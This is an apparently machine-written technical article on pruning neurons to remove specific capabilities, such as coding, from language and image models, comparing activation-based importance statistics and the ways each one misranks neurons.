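# Pruning neurons to remove capabilities: activation-statistics criteria and how they fail

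## What it means to prune a skill out of a network

Pruning is the deletion of parts of a trained neural network. Engineers mostly prune to make a network smaller and cheaper to run while preserving as much of its ability as they can. A smaller body of research uses pruning to remove an ability instead. Researchers look for the neurons that serve one skill, such as writing computer code, delete them, and check that the network can still do everything else. This work belongs to machine unlearning, a field that tries to make a trained model forget particular data or abilities without retraining it from scratch. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) gives two motives for it: some skills are risky in the hands of bad actors or in a model whose goals differ from its user's, and training data may contain private or copyrighted material that should be removed.

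One skill can depend heavily on a small number of components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that when five of a language model's more than a thousand attention heads were disabled, its performance in mathematics collapsed while its general knowledge and fluency survived. Such components are hard to find. Even a small language model has so many neurons that switching off each one in turn to see what breaks is slow. A faster method is to record how strongly each neuron responds to text that needs the skill and to text that does not, then choose neurons by comparing the two. Most of the direct evidence on this method dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from models that are small or old by present standards.

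### Feed-forward neurons and attention neurons

The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Layers update these vectors one after another. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each vector separately. A neuron is one coordinate inside a block, and its activation, z, is its value on a given token or image.

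Write x for the vector that enters a feed-forward block. Neuron k then has the activation

z_k = σ(w_k · x + b_k)

where w_k is the neuron's row in the input matrix W_IN, b_k is a constant called the bias, and σ is the activation function. Two functions are common: ReLU turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and GELU does nearly the same with a smoother curve. The block multiplies its activations by an output matrix W_OUT, so that each neuron adds z_k times its own column of W_OUT to the token's vector. To delete the neuron, Pochinkov and Schoots set its row of W_IN, its bias and its column of W_OUT to zero. Its activation becomes σ(0), which is zero for ReLU and GELU alike, and the empty column would block any other value from reaching the rest of the network.

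An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For token i, a head computes a weight A_ij for each token j that it can draw on, and turns the vector x_j of that token into a value vector with the matrix W_V. It then adds the value vectors up:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_V x_j + b_V), with A_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here q_i and k_j are the query and key vectors, which the head computes from tokens i and j, and d is their dimension. The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. An output matrix W_O maps z_i back into the token's vector. Each coordinate of z_i is called a pre-out neuron because it comes just before the output matrix. Deleting a pre-out neuron means zeroing its row of W_V, its entry in the bias b_V and its column of W_O.

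Pochinkov and Schoots also tried pruning value neurons, the coordinates of the value vector before the attention weights apply. The results on OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta, were almost identical. This is expected, because zeroing a coordinate of every value vector also zeroes the matching pre-out neuron. The two choices differ only in which activations one measures.

Feed-forward neurons have an activation function, but none follows W_V in attention, so a pre-out neuron takes negative values as readily as positive ones. This difference affects every statistic of the neurons' activations. For example, counting how often an activation exceeds zero is sensible for a ReLU neuron but of little use for a pre-out neuron.

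*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) treats deletion as replacing a neuron's activation with a constant, which may be zero, the neuron's mean activation or its most common value. Erasing the neuron's weights gives zero, and most work on skill removal uses that value.

### Idle neurons and neurons that serve one skill

An engineer who prunes for efficiency needs only one dataset, a sample of what the model must still do, and can remove components that contribute little on that sample. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses a dataset in this way to choose redundant attention heads. When the heads were chosen using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the pruned GPT-2-XL scored 0.61 on that test, compared with 0.20 when they were chosen at random. The pruned models also recited less of their training data word for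 word, although no dataset of memorised passages was used to choose the heads.

Removing a skill requires two datasets. The forget set represents the skill to be removed, and the retain set represents the abilities to be kept. The goal is selective removal, which means a large loss of performance on the forget set with a small loss on the retain set. Deleting an idle neuron does not help, because performance stays the same on both sets. Deleting a neuron that the network uses heavily on both sets does not help either, because it also hurts performance on the retain set.

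Deleting every neuron that the forget set excites, without checking a retain set, can damage abilities that should be kept. *Forget-It-All* (2026), a study of image generators, includes such a baseline, which does not spare the neurons that serve no concept in particular. It forgot the targeted concepts but produced poor images. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) selected neurons by the variance of their activations on 40 examples from a forget set, then repeated the selection on 40 examples from the retain set. A minority of the neurons in the first selection reappeared in the second. The paper suggests that this generic minority probably explains the small loss of general ability on another benchmark.

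The same ranking of neurons can be used to preserve a skill or to remove it, depending on which end of the ranking the researcher deletes. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) compares the two. Its "selective pruning" keeps the neurons that a target task needs, and its "reverse pruning" removes them. After reverse pruning of 10 per cent, performance on the target task was close to zero, while performance on other tasks held up fairly well. Pochinkov and Schoots use "selective pruning" in the opposite sense, to mean removing a skill.

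A dataset represents a skill only roughly. About a tenth of the Pile, the collection of general text that Pochinkov and Schoots used as a retain set, is code. They filtered out documents labelled as coming from GitHub, and expect that more thorough filtering would have improved their results slightly. But better curation has limits. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) gave a training-based unlearning method the exact passages to suppress, and every model tested also became worse at reproducing passages it was supposed to keep. The paper relates this to the training corpus, where the material that supports any one work overlaps with material that supports many others. Pochinkov and Schoots also concede that their method cannot remove a skill for which nobody has a dataset.

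### The procedure step by step

Pochinkov and Schoots first presented their method at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, under the title *Dissecting Large Language Models*. Their main experiments remove coding ability, using GitHub code in many programming languages as the forget set and the filtered Pile as the retain set. They also used the same procedure to try to separate Python from code in general, and bird recognition from recognition of everything else in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

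1. Run the model on both datasets and collect about 100,000 next-token predictions. Each text contributes at most 1,000 tokens, so that the sample stays diverse.
2. For every neuron, keep a running importance statistic on each dataset, such as the average size of its activation. The program updates the statistic as the tokens go by and never has to store the activations themselves.
3. Give each neuron a score by dividing its importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set.
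4. Delete the neurons with the highest scores. In the main experiments this is 2 per cent of the feed-forward neurons.
5. Return to the first step with the pruned model, and continue until a stopping point.

The score in the third step is

Score(n) = I(D_forget, n) / (I(D_retain, n) + ε)

where n is the neuron, I is the chosen importance statistic and ε is a small constant, which keeps the division from blowing up when a neuron is silent on the retain set. Suppose the statistic is the average size of the activation. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6. One that averages 3.0 on both scores about 1 and stays, however busy it is. The ratio takes no account of absolute size: a faint neuron that averages 0.06 on code and 0.01 on general text also scores about 6, as long as ε is much smaller than 0.01, even though deleting it may change very little. (For whole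 attention heads Pochinkov and Schoots describe the ratio the other way up, in which case the lowest values mark the heads to remove.)

They settled on a sample of 100,000 predictions after trying sizes from a thousand to a million. Larger samples made the pruning more targeted but proportionally slower. They left alone the input and output tables, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, because changes there could damage the model's generality or ban particular words in every context. For their analysis, they pruned 2 per cent of the neurons in each of 50 rounds, until none remained, and tested the model after each round. In practice, one would stop much sooner, for instance when accuracy on the retain set has fallen by a set amount. As a baseline, they also deleted neurons at random. All of this ran on a single consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 4090. *Modularity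 in Transformers* (2024) later used selective pruning to study Mistral 7B, a somewhat newer language model, and a vision transformer.

Recomputing the statistics after every round of pruning can catch backups, which networks often contain. When researchers delete the part that performs a task, another part that had contributed little may take over, and statistics from the intact model would not have identified it. Recomputing requires 50 rounds of measurement instead of one.

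The evidence that repeating the measurement after each cut is worth the extra work is weaker than the main text of *Dissecting Language Models* suggests. Pochinkov and Schoots write there that iterative pruning performs slightly better. Their appendix compares repeated cuts of 2 per cent on OPT-1.3B with single cuts of 2, 4, 6 per cent and so on, chosen from the intact model's activations. Single cuts did slightly better in the early stages, by a margin close to statistical error. In the later stages, accuracy on code, the skill being removed, rose again over several consecutive steps with single cuts. This evidence gives little reason to repeat the measurement when removing only a few per cent of a model. Repetition looks safer for deep cuts, though the comparison covers one model and one pair of datasets.

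### Measuring success

For language models, the basic measure is next-token accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's most probable guess is correct. Before any pruning, OPT-1.3B correctly predicts about 70 per cent of tokens in code and about 51 per cent of those in the Pile. Commas, line breaks and words like "the" make up much of both totals, and a model can keep predicting them long after it has lost any meaningful skill. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore also report a stricter version that ignores the 50 most common tokens. They report a looser version too, which counts a prediction as correct if the true token is among the model's top ten guesses. For image models, the measure is the share of images classified correctly.

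Perplexity uses the probabilities themselves:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_t log p_t)

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next and N is the number of tokens. A model that always hesitated between ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10. OPT-1.3B has an average loss (the expression inside the exponential) of 2.52 on the Pile, which makes a perplexity of about 12.5. Accuracy stops at zero, whereas perplexity can grow without limit, and it rises when the model loses confidence in a correct guess even if the guess stays the same. The two can therefore give rather different impressions of the same pruned model.

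Both have to be measured on the forget set and the retain set. Pochinkov and Schoots summarize each run by subtracting the accuracy drop on the retain set from the drop on the forget set after every round and reporting the largest gap. This number is easy to compare across methods, but it hides how much accuracy the model lost on the retain set. A gap of 50 points may come from drops of 55 and 5, which is a good result, or from drops of 80 and 30, which leave the model badly damaged. The gap also depends on which dataset is to be forgotten. Even random pruning reaches a different largest gap when the task is to forget general text and keep code than when it is the reverse, so a result in one direction is a poor guide to the other.

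The area under the curve measures how separately pruning removes two skills over the entire run. The curve plots accuracy on one skill against accuracy on the other after each round, each as a fraction of its starting value. It runs from the corner where both skills are intact to the corner where both are gone. The area is scaled to equal 1 when the curve follows the diagonal, which happens if pruning harms both skills equally. If one skill disappears completely before the other declines at all, the area is 0 or 2, depending on which goes first. The "separability percentage" is the area's distance from 1, times 100, so areas of 0.3 and 1.7 both give 70 per cent.

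The percentage is at best a rough guide to separability. It need not rise in proportion to separability, so 70 per cent may not mean twice as separable as 35. It measures distance from an ideal diagonal, but a comparison with the curve for random pruning in the same model would be fairer. Much of the area also comes from late rounds, when the model is already useless, while practitioners care about the first few. A low value may also reflect a poor criterion for choosing neurons, even if a better one could separate the network's skills.

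All these measures record what the model does just after pruning, so they can't show whether the skill returns with further training. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* describes hundreds of small experiments with many unlearning methods, including neuron ablation. Almost every method raised the loss on the forget set, but the lost accuracy typically returned almost as soon as the model was trained further. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test for this recovery, because retraining large models is costly.

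### Four views of importance

The procedure works with any importance statistic, and researchers disagree about what makes a neuron important. Some hold that a neuron matters when its activation is far from zero, because most neurons are at zero when the input contains nothing relevant to them. Others hold that it matters when its activation varies, because an activation that never changes carries no information about the input, however large it is. A third approach weighs activation by its effect on the output. For example, *SIMU* (2025) scales each feed-forward neuron from zero up to its actual activation and adds up the gradients, which measure how strongly the model's answer responds along the way. Other researchers doubt that the single neuron is the right thing to remove. Some of them cut whole attention heads, while *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) makes low-rank edits to the weights,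 which change only a few directions that may each run through many neurons.

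## The view that a neuron matters when its activation is far from zero

Deleting a neuron sets its activation to zero on every token. Nothing changes on tokens where the activation was already zero, but the network loses a large contribution where it was far from zero. This is the main argument for measuring a neuron's importance by how far its activation is from zero.

Since a neuron adds z · w_out to the token's vector, where w_out is its column of the output matrix, deleting it moves the block's output by a distance of

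|z| · ‖w_out‖

where ‖w_out‖ is the length of that column. This holds for feed-forward neurons and for pre-out neurons in attention. The average of |z| over a dataset is therefore proportional to the average distance by which deletion moves the block's output on that dataset. What later layers do with the change is a separate matter.

The length of the column differs from neuron to neuron. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) note in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* that a small activation could have a large effect if the weights it multiplies are large. This matters less for skill removal than for ordinary pruning, because the score compares each neuron only with itself on another dataset. The column's length therefore cancels out of the ratio if ε is negligible.

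### Why zero looks like a default

Pochinkov and Schoots assume that a typical neuron's activation is zero on most inputs and nonzero only when the neuron contributes relevant information. The evidence for this is strongest in models that use ReLU. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that on average only 3.0 per cent of the feed-forward activations in T5-Base, a language model, are nonzero on a given input, compared with 6.3 per cent in ViT-B16, an image model. The share was even smaller in larger transformers.

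Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied the OPT family, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of the feed-forward neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Many of the others in the early layers responded to only a few tokens, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. The never-active neurons were all in the first half of the network, whereas *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* found sparse activations at every depth. The two results are compatible because neurons in the second half can activate occasionally, say once in a thousand tokens, and still be at zero nearly all the time.

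Negative biases help explain why many activations are zero. A ReLU neuron with a negative bias has an activation above zero only when its input matches its weights well enough to overcome the bias. In early experiments on OPT-1.3B, Pochinkov found that in most layers, over 80 per cent of the feed-forward biases were negative.

Most current language models have replaced plain ReLU units with gated ones. In a common design, SwiGLU, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

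z = (w_up · x) · SiLU(w_gate · x), with SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU is a smooth function that resembles ReLU but gives small negative values for negative inputs. It almost never gives exactly zero, so models that use it have few activations that are exactly zero, but many that are close to it. Liu and colleagues recorded activations in Llama-3-8B while it processed web text. Inside both the attention and the feed-forward blocks, the values formed a single sharp peak at zero with long tails on either side. These distributions pool all the neurons at one point in the network, so individual neurons could still have values centred on some other number.

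Liu and colleagues then set the smallest activations to zero on each token, throughout the model. With 40 per cent of activations removed, the perplexity of Llama-3-8B rose only from 5.87 to 6.21. It was 6.67 at 50 per cent and 9.06 at 65 per cent. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured what share of activations they could zero in the feed-forward blocks of the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families while keeping at least 99 per cent of the model's original performance. For the neurons that feed the output matrix, the share was 44 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 74 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

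In newer models too, an activation near zero does seem to indicate, at least roughly, that nothing relevant to the neuron is present. But these tests remove only the small activations, which are a different set on each token. Deleting a neuron permanently removes its large activations too, and a model may tolerate that much less well.

There is less evidence for attention. Pochinkov and Schoots plotted a hundred pre-out neurons from one layer of OPT-125M, and most could be described as having a default activation of zero.

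### Counting how often a neuron is active

Engineers were removing neurons that often output zero well before anyone tried to remove a skill from a language model. In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) defined a neuron's average percentage of zeros as the share of its outputs that equal zero after ReLU. On 50,000 ImageNet images, 631 neurons in the image classifier VGG-16 output zero more than 90 per cent of the time. They argued that such neurons contribute very little to later layers and can be removed.

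Activation frequency is the same measurement turned around:

I_freq(D, n) = (1/N) · #{d in D : z(d) > 0}

Here D is the dataset, N is the number of tokens in it, z(d) is the neuron's activation on token d, and # counts the tokens that meet the condition. In a ReLU network, the frequency is 1 minus the share of zeros. Hu and colleagues deleted neurons with a low frequency on one dataset. In his early experiments in 2023, Pochinkov instead compared each feed-forward neuron's frequency on two datasets.

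Activation frequency suits ReLU neurons because they are either off, contributing nothing, or on. But it ignores how strongly a neuron is on, so activations of 0.01 and 10 count equally. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that rare activations can matter. In their first round of pruning on VGG-16, they cut the last convolutional layer from 512 neurons to 488 and the next layer from 4,096 to 3,477. Accuracy fell from 68.4 to 64.1 per cent, then rose to 71.2 per cent after retraining. The deleted neurons had therefore contributed to accuracy, although retraining made up for their loss. Pochinkov and Schoots do not retrain after removing a skill, so a similar loss on the retain set would remain.

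The frequency criterion fails for attention neurons. Suppose a pre-out neuron ranges evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 on general text and between −5 and 5 on code. It is positive half the time on both, so the ratio of frequencies is 1, yet deleting the neuron changes the block's output fifty times as much on code. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore left frequency out when they pruned attention neurons.

Gated units have the same problem. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, but the other factor in the product, w_up · x, can be large and take either sign, so the sign of the activation is little help in telling whether the neuron is active. Liu and colleagues describe a related flaw in which methods that apply ReLU's rule to models trained without ReLU discard sizeable negative values while keeping smaller positive ones. GELU is a milder case because it has no second factor and falls only to about −0.17.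 Pochinkov found that frequency worked about as well on Galactica's GELU neurons as on OPT's ReLU neurons, which he had not expected.

Counting every nonzero activation would not fix the statistic, because almost all activations in a SwiGLU model are nonzero on any text, so nearly every neuron would get a ratio of 1. One could instead count the activations whose absolute value exceeds a threshold. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) describes setting such thresholds from about 20,000 tokens of text, with a separate threshold for each weight matrix. That method uses the thresholds to decide which activations to skip on a given token, but they could also be used to count how often a neuron's activation exceeds them. The ranking of neurons would then depend on the thresholds chosen.

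### Measuring how far activations go

The alternatives to counting use the size of the activation and ignore its sign, so they work for ReLU, gated and attention neurons alike. Three of them appear in work on skill removal:

- Mean absolute activation: I_abs(D, n) = (1/N) Σ_d |z(d)|
- Root-mean-square activation: I_rms(D, n) = √((1/N) Σ_d z(d)²)
- Root-absolute activation: I_sqrt(D, n) = (1/N) Σ_d √|z(d)|

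Efficiency researchers have also used the mean absolute activation. Valicenti, Vidal and Patnaik (2023), in *Mini-GPTs*, computed it separately for legal, medical and other specialised text, then removed the parts of a model whose average fell below a fixed threshold on that text. With a threshold of 0.001, OPT-1.3B shrank by about a tenth, and its perplexity on a translation dataset rose from 17.2 to 26.6 before any retraining. A Llama model of similar size lost less than 0.3 per cent of its parameters at the same threshold and hardly changed. With a threshold of 0.1, the Llama model shrank by about 30 per cent and its perplexity on medical text rose from 3.2 to over 69,000. Valicenti and colleagues also pruned layers outside the scope of this method, so removing neurons may not account for all the damage, but the results show that a part with a small average activation is not necessarily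 dispensable.

Pochinkov's early experiments used the mean absolute and root-absolute activations for attention neurons. The 2024 paper with Schoots dropped the root-absolute activation, added the root mean square, and made the mean absolute activation the default for both kinds of neuron.

The three statistics differ in how they weigh strong activations against frequent ones. Take a neuron that is at zero except on a share p of tokens, where its activation has size a. Then

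rms = a√p, abs = ap, sqrt = p√a

If the neuron becomes active twice as often, abs and sqrt double, while rms grows by a factor of 1.41. If its activations become twice as strong, abs and rms double, while sqrt grows by a factor of 1.41. A ranking by rms therefore favours neurons that respond more strongly on the forget set than on the retain set, while a ranking by sqrt favours neurons that respond more often on the forget set. The mean absolute activation (abs) weights both differences equally.

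Pochinkov tried the square root because of neurons whose activations centre far from zero. A slight shift in such a neuron's activations between datasets can change abs a good deal, even though the neuron may be doing much the same thing on both. For example, a neuron whose activation is always near 5 on general text and near 6 on code has a ratio of 1.2 by abs and about 1.1 by sqrt. A neuron that is usually at zero and becomes active 1.15 times as often on code has a ratio of 1.15 by both. The shifted neuron would therefore be pruned first under abs but not under sqrt. The square root reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a large enough shift will still move the neuron up the ranking.

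### A neuron that fires rarely but strongly

The choice between these statistics can change whether a neuron is pruned. Suppose a neuron's activation on the forget set is 0 for 99 per cent of tokens and 10 for the remaining 1 per cent. On the retain set, it is always 0.1 or −0.1. The table gives the three statistics, along with two extremes, the largest absolute value and the share of nonzero activations.

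| Statistic | Forget set | Retain set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Root mean square (rms) | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Mean absolute (abs) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Root-absolute (sqrt) | 0.032 | 0.316 | 0.1 |
| Share that differs from zero | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

Given the same activations, this neuron is a strong candidate for deletion under rms and neutral under abs. Under sqrt, it looks like a neuron that mainly serves the retain set.

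If the skill depends on the rare firing, rms is the right statistic to use. Deleting the neuron removes a contribution of size 10 exactly where the skill needs it and causes a change of only 0.1 everywhere else. The average displacement, which the mean absolute activation measures, is the same on both sets, but equal displacement need not mean equal harm. Many small changes may do almost nothing while one large change causes a mistake. This is plausible because the models tested by Liu and colleagues tolerated the loss of many small activations on every token. If harm grows with the square of the displacement, it is on average a hundred times greater on the forget set here, and rms tracks it.

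Neurons with such narrow roles exist. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 feed-forward neurons in the largest OPT model that each detect one to five tokens. A neuron that detects a token appearing once in every hundred tokens of code would be at zero the rest of the time. The damage from deleting it might also be easy to overlook. If deletion spoils only the predictions made where the neuron fires, next-token accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point, but a program with one wrong token in every hundred will usually not run.

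But a rare, large activation may have nothing to do with the skill. Voita and colleagues excluded the marker at the start of each text from their search for detectors, because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. Some models also have "massive activations", a few values far larger than the rest. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute odd results in some layers of Gemma 3 to them. When sampling, Pochinkov and Schoots leave out the last token of each text but keep the first, so values tied to the start of a text would enter their statistics.

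Such outliers can hide a useful neuron. For example, a neuron's activation might have size 1 on code and 0.1 on general text, except on one token in every thousand, where it reaches 100 in both datasets. Without the outliers, the code-to-general ratio is 10 by rms and abs, and 3.2 by sqrt. With them, it falls to 1.05 by rms, 5.5 by abs and 3.1 by sqrt. The root mean square is the best of the three measures when the rare firing is specific to the skill and the worst when it is common to all text. The mean absolute activation is a compromise, which may be one reason to prefer it when nobody has looked at the individual neurons.

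Valicenti and colleagues propose that future work use the largest absolute value, which they suggest might be more robust against outliers. It would catch a rare firing that can be hidden in an average. But a single extreme token can set the maximum, so it looks more fragile than any of the averages for choosing between two datasets.

The choice of power can matter in skill removal, although Szatkowski and colleagues got very similar results when they raised absolute activations to the power 0.5, 1 or 2 before deciding which to keep. They decided separately for each token, and raising absolute values to a positive power doesn't change their order, so the largest activations on any one token were the same for all three powers and only the cut-off moved. In skill removal, one averages over thousands of tokens after applying the power, and this can change the order of the neurons, as it does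 in the rare-firing example.

### Is zero the right point of reference?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a model's components. Besides replacing a component's activation with its mean, researchers have therefore tried replacing it with its activation on a different input or with a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss.

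Despite this objection, the arithmetic at the start of this section holds. Replacing the activation z with a constant c changes the block's output by |z − c| · ‖w_out‖. Erasing the neuron's weights sets c to zero, so the output changes in proportion to the activation's distance from zero, whether or not zero is a natural resting point.

The distance of a neuron's activation from zero measures how much deleting the neuron disturbs the network, which may differ from how much the neuron contributes to a skill. For example, a neuron whose activation is always 5 has a large mean absolute activation, and deleting it may do real damage. But its activation carries no information about the input. Deleting it is equivalent to subtracting a constant from the block's output, so adding that constant back would repair the damage completely.

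Replacing activations with their mean can do more damage than setting them to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting activations to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Pochinkov and Schoots tried to compensate for deleted neurons in OPT-1.3B by adding each one's average contribution on the retain set to the output bias, but this did not work well in early tests on pre-out neurons. These results come from small image networks and a preliminary test on one language model, so they do not show that zero is better in general. If a researcher does replace activations with their mean, the matching measure of importance is distance from the mean, which the standard deviation captures.

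## The view that a neuron matters when its activation varies

If a neuron's activation is always 5, an engineer can delete the neuron without changing the block's output by adding its constant contribution, 5 · w_out, to the block's output bias, a vector that the block adds for every token. The same method works if the activation is always 0.1 or −50. On this view, a neuron's importance depends on how much its activation varies, not on how far the activation is from zero.

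Pochinkov and Schoots state the argument in terms of information theory. A neuron that often takes many different values can transfer more information than one that always takes the same value. It follows that if a neuron's activation ranges more widely on code than on general text, the neuron probably provides more information when the model is processing code. They measure the range with the standard deviation:

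I_std(D, n) = √((1/N) Σ_d (z(d) − μ_D)²)

where μ_D is the neuron's mean activation on dataset D. The square of the standard deviation is the variance, σ².

The standard deviation is only a rough proxy for information. A neuron that takes the values −1 and 1 equally often has a standard deviation of 1 and can carry one bit per token. A neuron that takes each of 1,024 evenly spaced values between −0.1 and 0.1 equally often can carry ten bits per token, but its standard deviation is only about 0.06. This difference in scale matters little in skill removal, where the score compares each neuron with itself. But the standard deviation also includes any variation unrelated to the skill.

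### Matching the statistic to the replacement value

Suppose a researcher replaces a neuron's activation z with a constant c. Write E for the average over a dataset, and μ and σ² for the neuron's mean and variance on it. The average squared change is

E[(z − c)²] = E[(z − μ)²] + 2(μ − c) · E[z − μ] + (μ − c)²

The middle term is zero, because deviations from the mean average out to zero. This leaves

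E[(z − c)²] = σ² + (μ − c)²

Multiplying by ‖w_out‖² gives the average squared distance by which the replacement moves the block's output.

If c is zero, the right-hand side is σ² + μ², the square of the root-mean-square activation (rms), so rms is the right statistic for a researcher who sets activations to zero. If c is the mean, only the variance remains, so the standard deviation (std) is the right statistic for a researcher who sets activations to their mean. For any other constant, such as the neuron's most common value, the matching statistic is √(σ² + (μ − c)²).

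Pochinkov and Schoots include standard deviation among their importance statistics, but they delete neurons by setting them to zero. Standard deviation doesn't account for μ², the part of the disturbance that comes from losing the neuron's mean activation.

For many neurons this omission hardly matters. If a neuron is at zero except on a share p of tokens, where its activation has size a, then

std = a√(p(1 − p)) = rms · √(1 − p)

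If the neuron is active on 3 per cent of tokens, std is 98 per cent of rms, but if it is active on half of them, std is 71 per cent of rms. The two statistics therefore rank rarely active neurons almost identically, and these include most feed-forward neurons in ReLU models. Their rankings can differ sharply for a neuron whose mean is large compared with its spread, such as a pre-out neuron centred far from zero.

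The identity also shows that, of all constants, the mean minimizes the average squared change in the output of one block. But a smaller change there does not always mean less harm to the network, as with the small image networks mentioned earlier.

### Where the two statistics disagree

The neuron that is always at 5 has a standard deviation of zero on both the forget set and the retain set. Its std score is 0/(0 + ε) = 0, and its rms score is about 1. Neither score would lead to its deletion in skill removal. But an engineer who ranks neurons by std to prune for efficiency would delete it first, because it varies less than any other neuron. Setting it to zero without correcting the bias would move the block's output by 5 · ‖w_out‖ on every token, which could be one of the largest changes that removing a single neuron from that layer can cause.

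A small change to this example shows that std is also risky for skill removal. Suppose the neuron's mean is 5 on both datasets, with a standard deviation of 1 on code and 0.1 on general text. The std ratio is 10, so the neuron is a strong candidate for deletion. But setting it to zero moves the block's output by about 5 · ‖w_out‖ on both datasets, which is why the rms ratio is only 1.02. Setting the neuron to 5 instead would typically change its activation by 1 on code and 0.1 on general text, which matches the std ratio.

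A researcher who ranks neurons by std ratio can also miss a neuron whose mean differs between the datasets. Suppose its mean is 2 on the forget set and 0 on the retain set, and its standard deviation is 0.1 on both. The rms ratio is about 20, because zeroing the neuron typically changes its activation by about 2 on the forget set and about 0.1 on the retain set. The std ratio is 1, so the researcher would leave the neuron in place even though it separates the two datasets almost perfectly.

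### Each dataset's own mean

Pochinkov noticed the cause of this second error in his early experiments. The standard deviation is calculated around each dataset's own mean, so it does not change if the whole distribution shifts between datasets. This weakens the information argument, because the neuron in the last example provides little information about which piece of code is in the input but a lot about whether the input is code at all, and later layers may rely on that.

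He suggested measuring the spread around the mean of a common base distribution instead. With a shared reference point m, the importance statistic becomes

I_m(D, n) = √(σ_D² + (μ_D − m)²)

which is the square root of the identity above with m as the replacement value. The choice of m matters a good deal. The mean on the retain set is a natural choice if the researcher also plans to replace the neuron's activation with that mean. The mean over both datasets pooled together looks more neutral, but it hides shifts too. If the datasets are the same size, the pooled mean lies halfway between their means, so each is equally far from it and the shift adds the same amount to both sides of the ratio.

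The table gives the ratio of forget-set to retain-set importance for four neurons, with a negligible ε and datasets of equal size.

| Neuron | rms | std, own means | Spread around retain mean | Spread around pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 5 on both; std 1 on forget, 0.1 on retain | 1.02 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean 2 on forget, 0 on retain; std 0.1 on both | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Mean 7 on forget, 5 on retain; std 0.1 on both | 1.4 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
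| Mean 0 on forget, 2 on retain; std 0.1 on both | 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 1 |

The neuron with a mean activation of 7 on the forget set and 5 on the retain set can be identified only by its spread around the retain mean. Fixing it at 5 would change its activation by about 2 on the forget set and 0.1 on the retain set. Setting it to zero would be barely selective, because it would change the activation by about 7 on the forget set and 5 on the retain set.

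The neuron in the last row gets the same high score for a different reason. It is nearly inactive on the forget set, so deleting it in the usual way would remove almost nothing there. Fixing its activation at 2 would add a signal to the forget set that normally accompanies general text. This might well lower performance on code, but it would do so by disrupting later layers while leaving the neurons that serve the skill in place. A researcher who wants to remove the skill might prefer to exclude such neurons.

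Pochinkov and Schoots had little success with setting pruned neurons to their mean activation on the retain set. This may be partly because their default statistic, the mean absolute activation, suits setting neurons to zero. A fair test would change the statistic and the replacement value together.

### Pruning by variance and restoring the mean

Engineers who prune for efficiency have made that pairing work. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, prune the feed-forward blocks of image classifiers. They record the mean and variance of each neuron's activation, delete the neurons with the lowest variance anywhere in the network, and add each deleted neuron's mean contribution to the output bias:

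b_out′ = b_out + Σ_j μ_j · w_out,j

where j runs over the deleted neurons. Their main tests use DeiT-Base, a vision transformer that classifies 81.7 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. With 20 per cent of its feed-forward neurons gone, accuracy was still 80.9 per cent before any retraining. With half of them gone, it was 66.4 per cent.

Most of that remaining accuracy depended on the bias correction. When Berisha and colleagues deleted half the neurons by variance without restoring their means, accuracy fell to 26.0 per cent. It was 55.2 per cent when they restored the means but did not select neurons by variance. In this network at least, ranking neurons by variance and then setting them to zero works poorly, as expected from the identity.

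Variance is also concentrated in a minority of neurons, which helps explain why the method can delete so many. In DeiT-Base, nearly 60 per cent of the feed-forward neurons account for only a tenth of the variance. The method does more damage in other architectures. The accuracy of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, fell from 82.9 to 16.8 per cent after it lost half its feed-forward neurons, although ten more epochs of training brought it back to 81.3 per cent.

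Where the variance is measured also matters. Berisha and colleagues also ranked neurons by the variance of the activation function's input, and accuracy at 50 per cent pruning fell to 0.4 per cent. GELU maps a wide range of negative inputs to a narrow band just below zero, so a neuron's input can vary a lot while its output, which is all that later layers receive, hardly varies.

They call variance the optimal criterion when the mean replaces the activation. That is true of the error in the activations themselves, but the error in the block's output also depends on the length of each neuron's output column. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, include it. Their method, FLAP, scores each neuron by

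S_j = σ_j² · ‖w_out,j‖²

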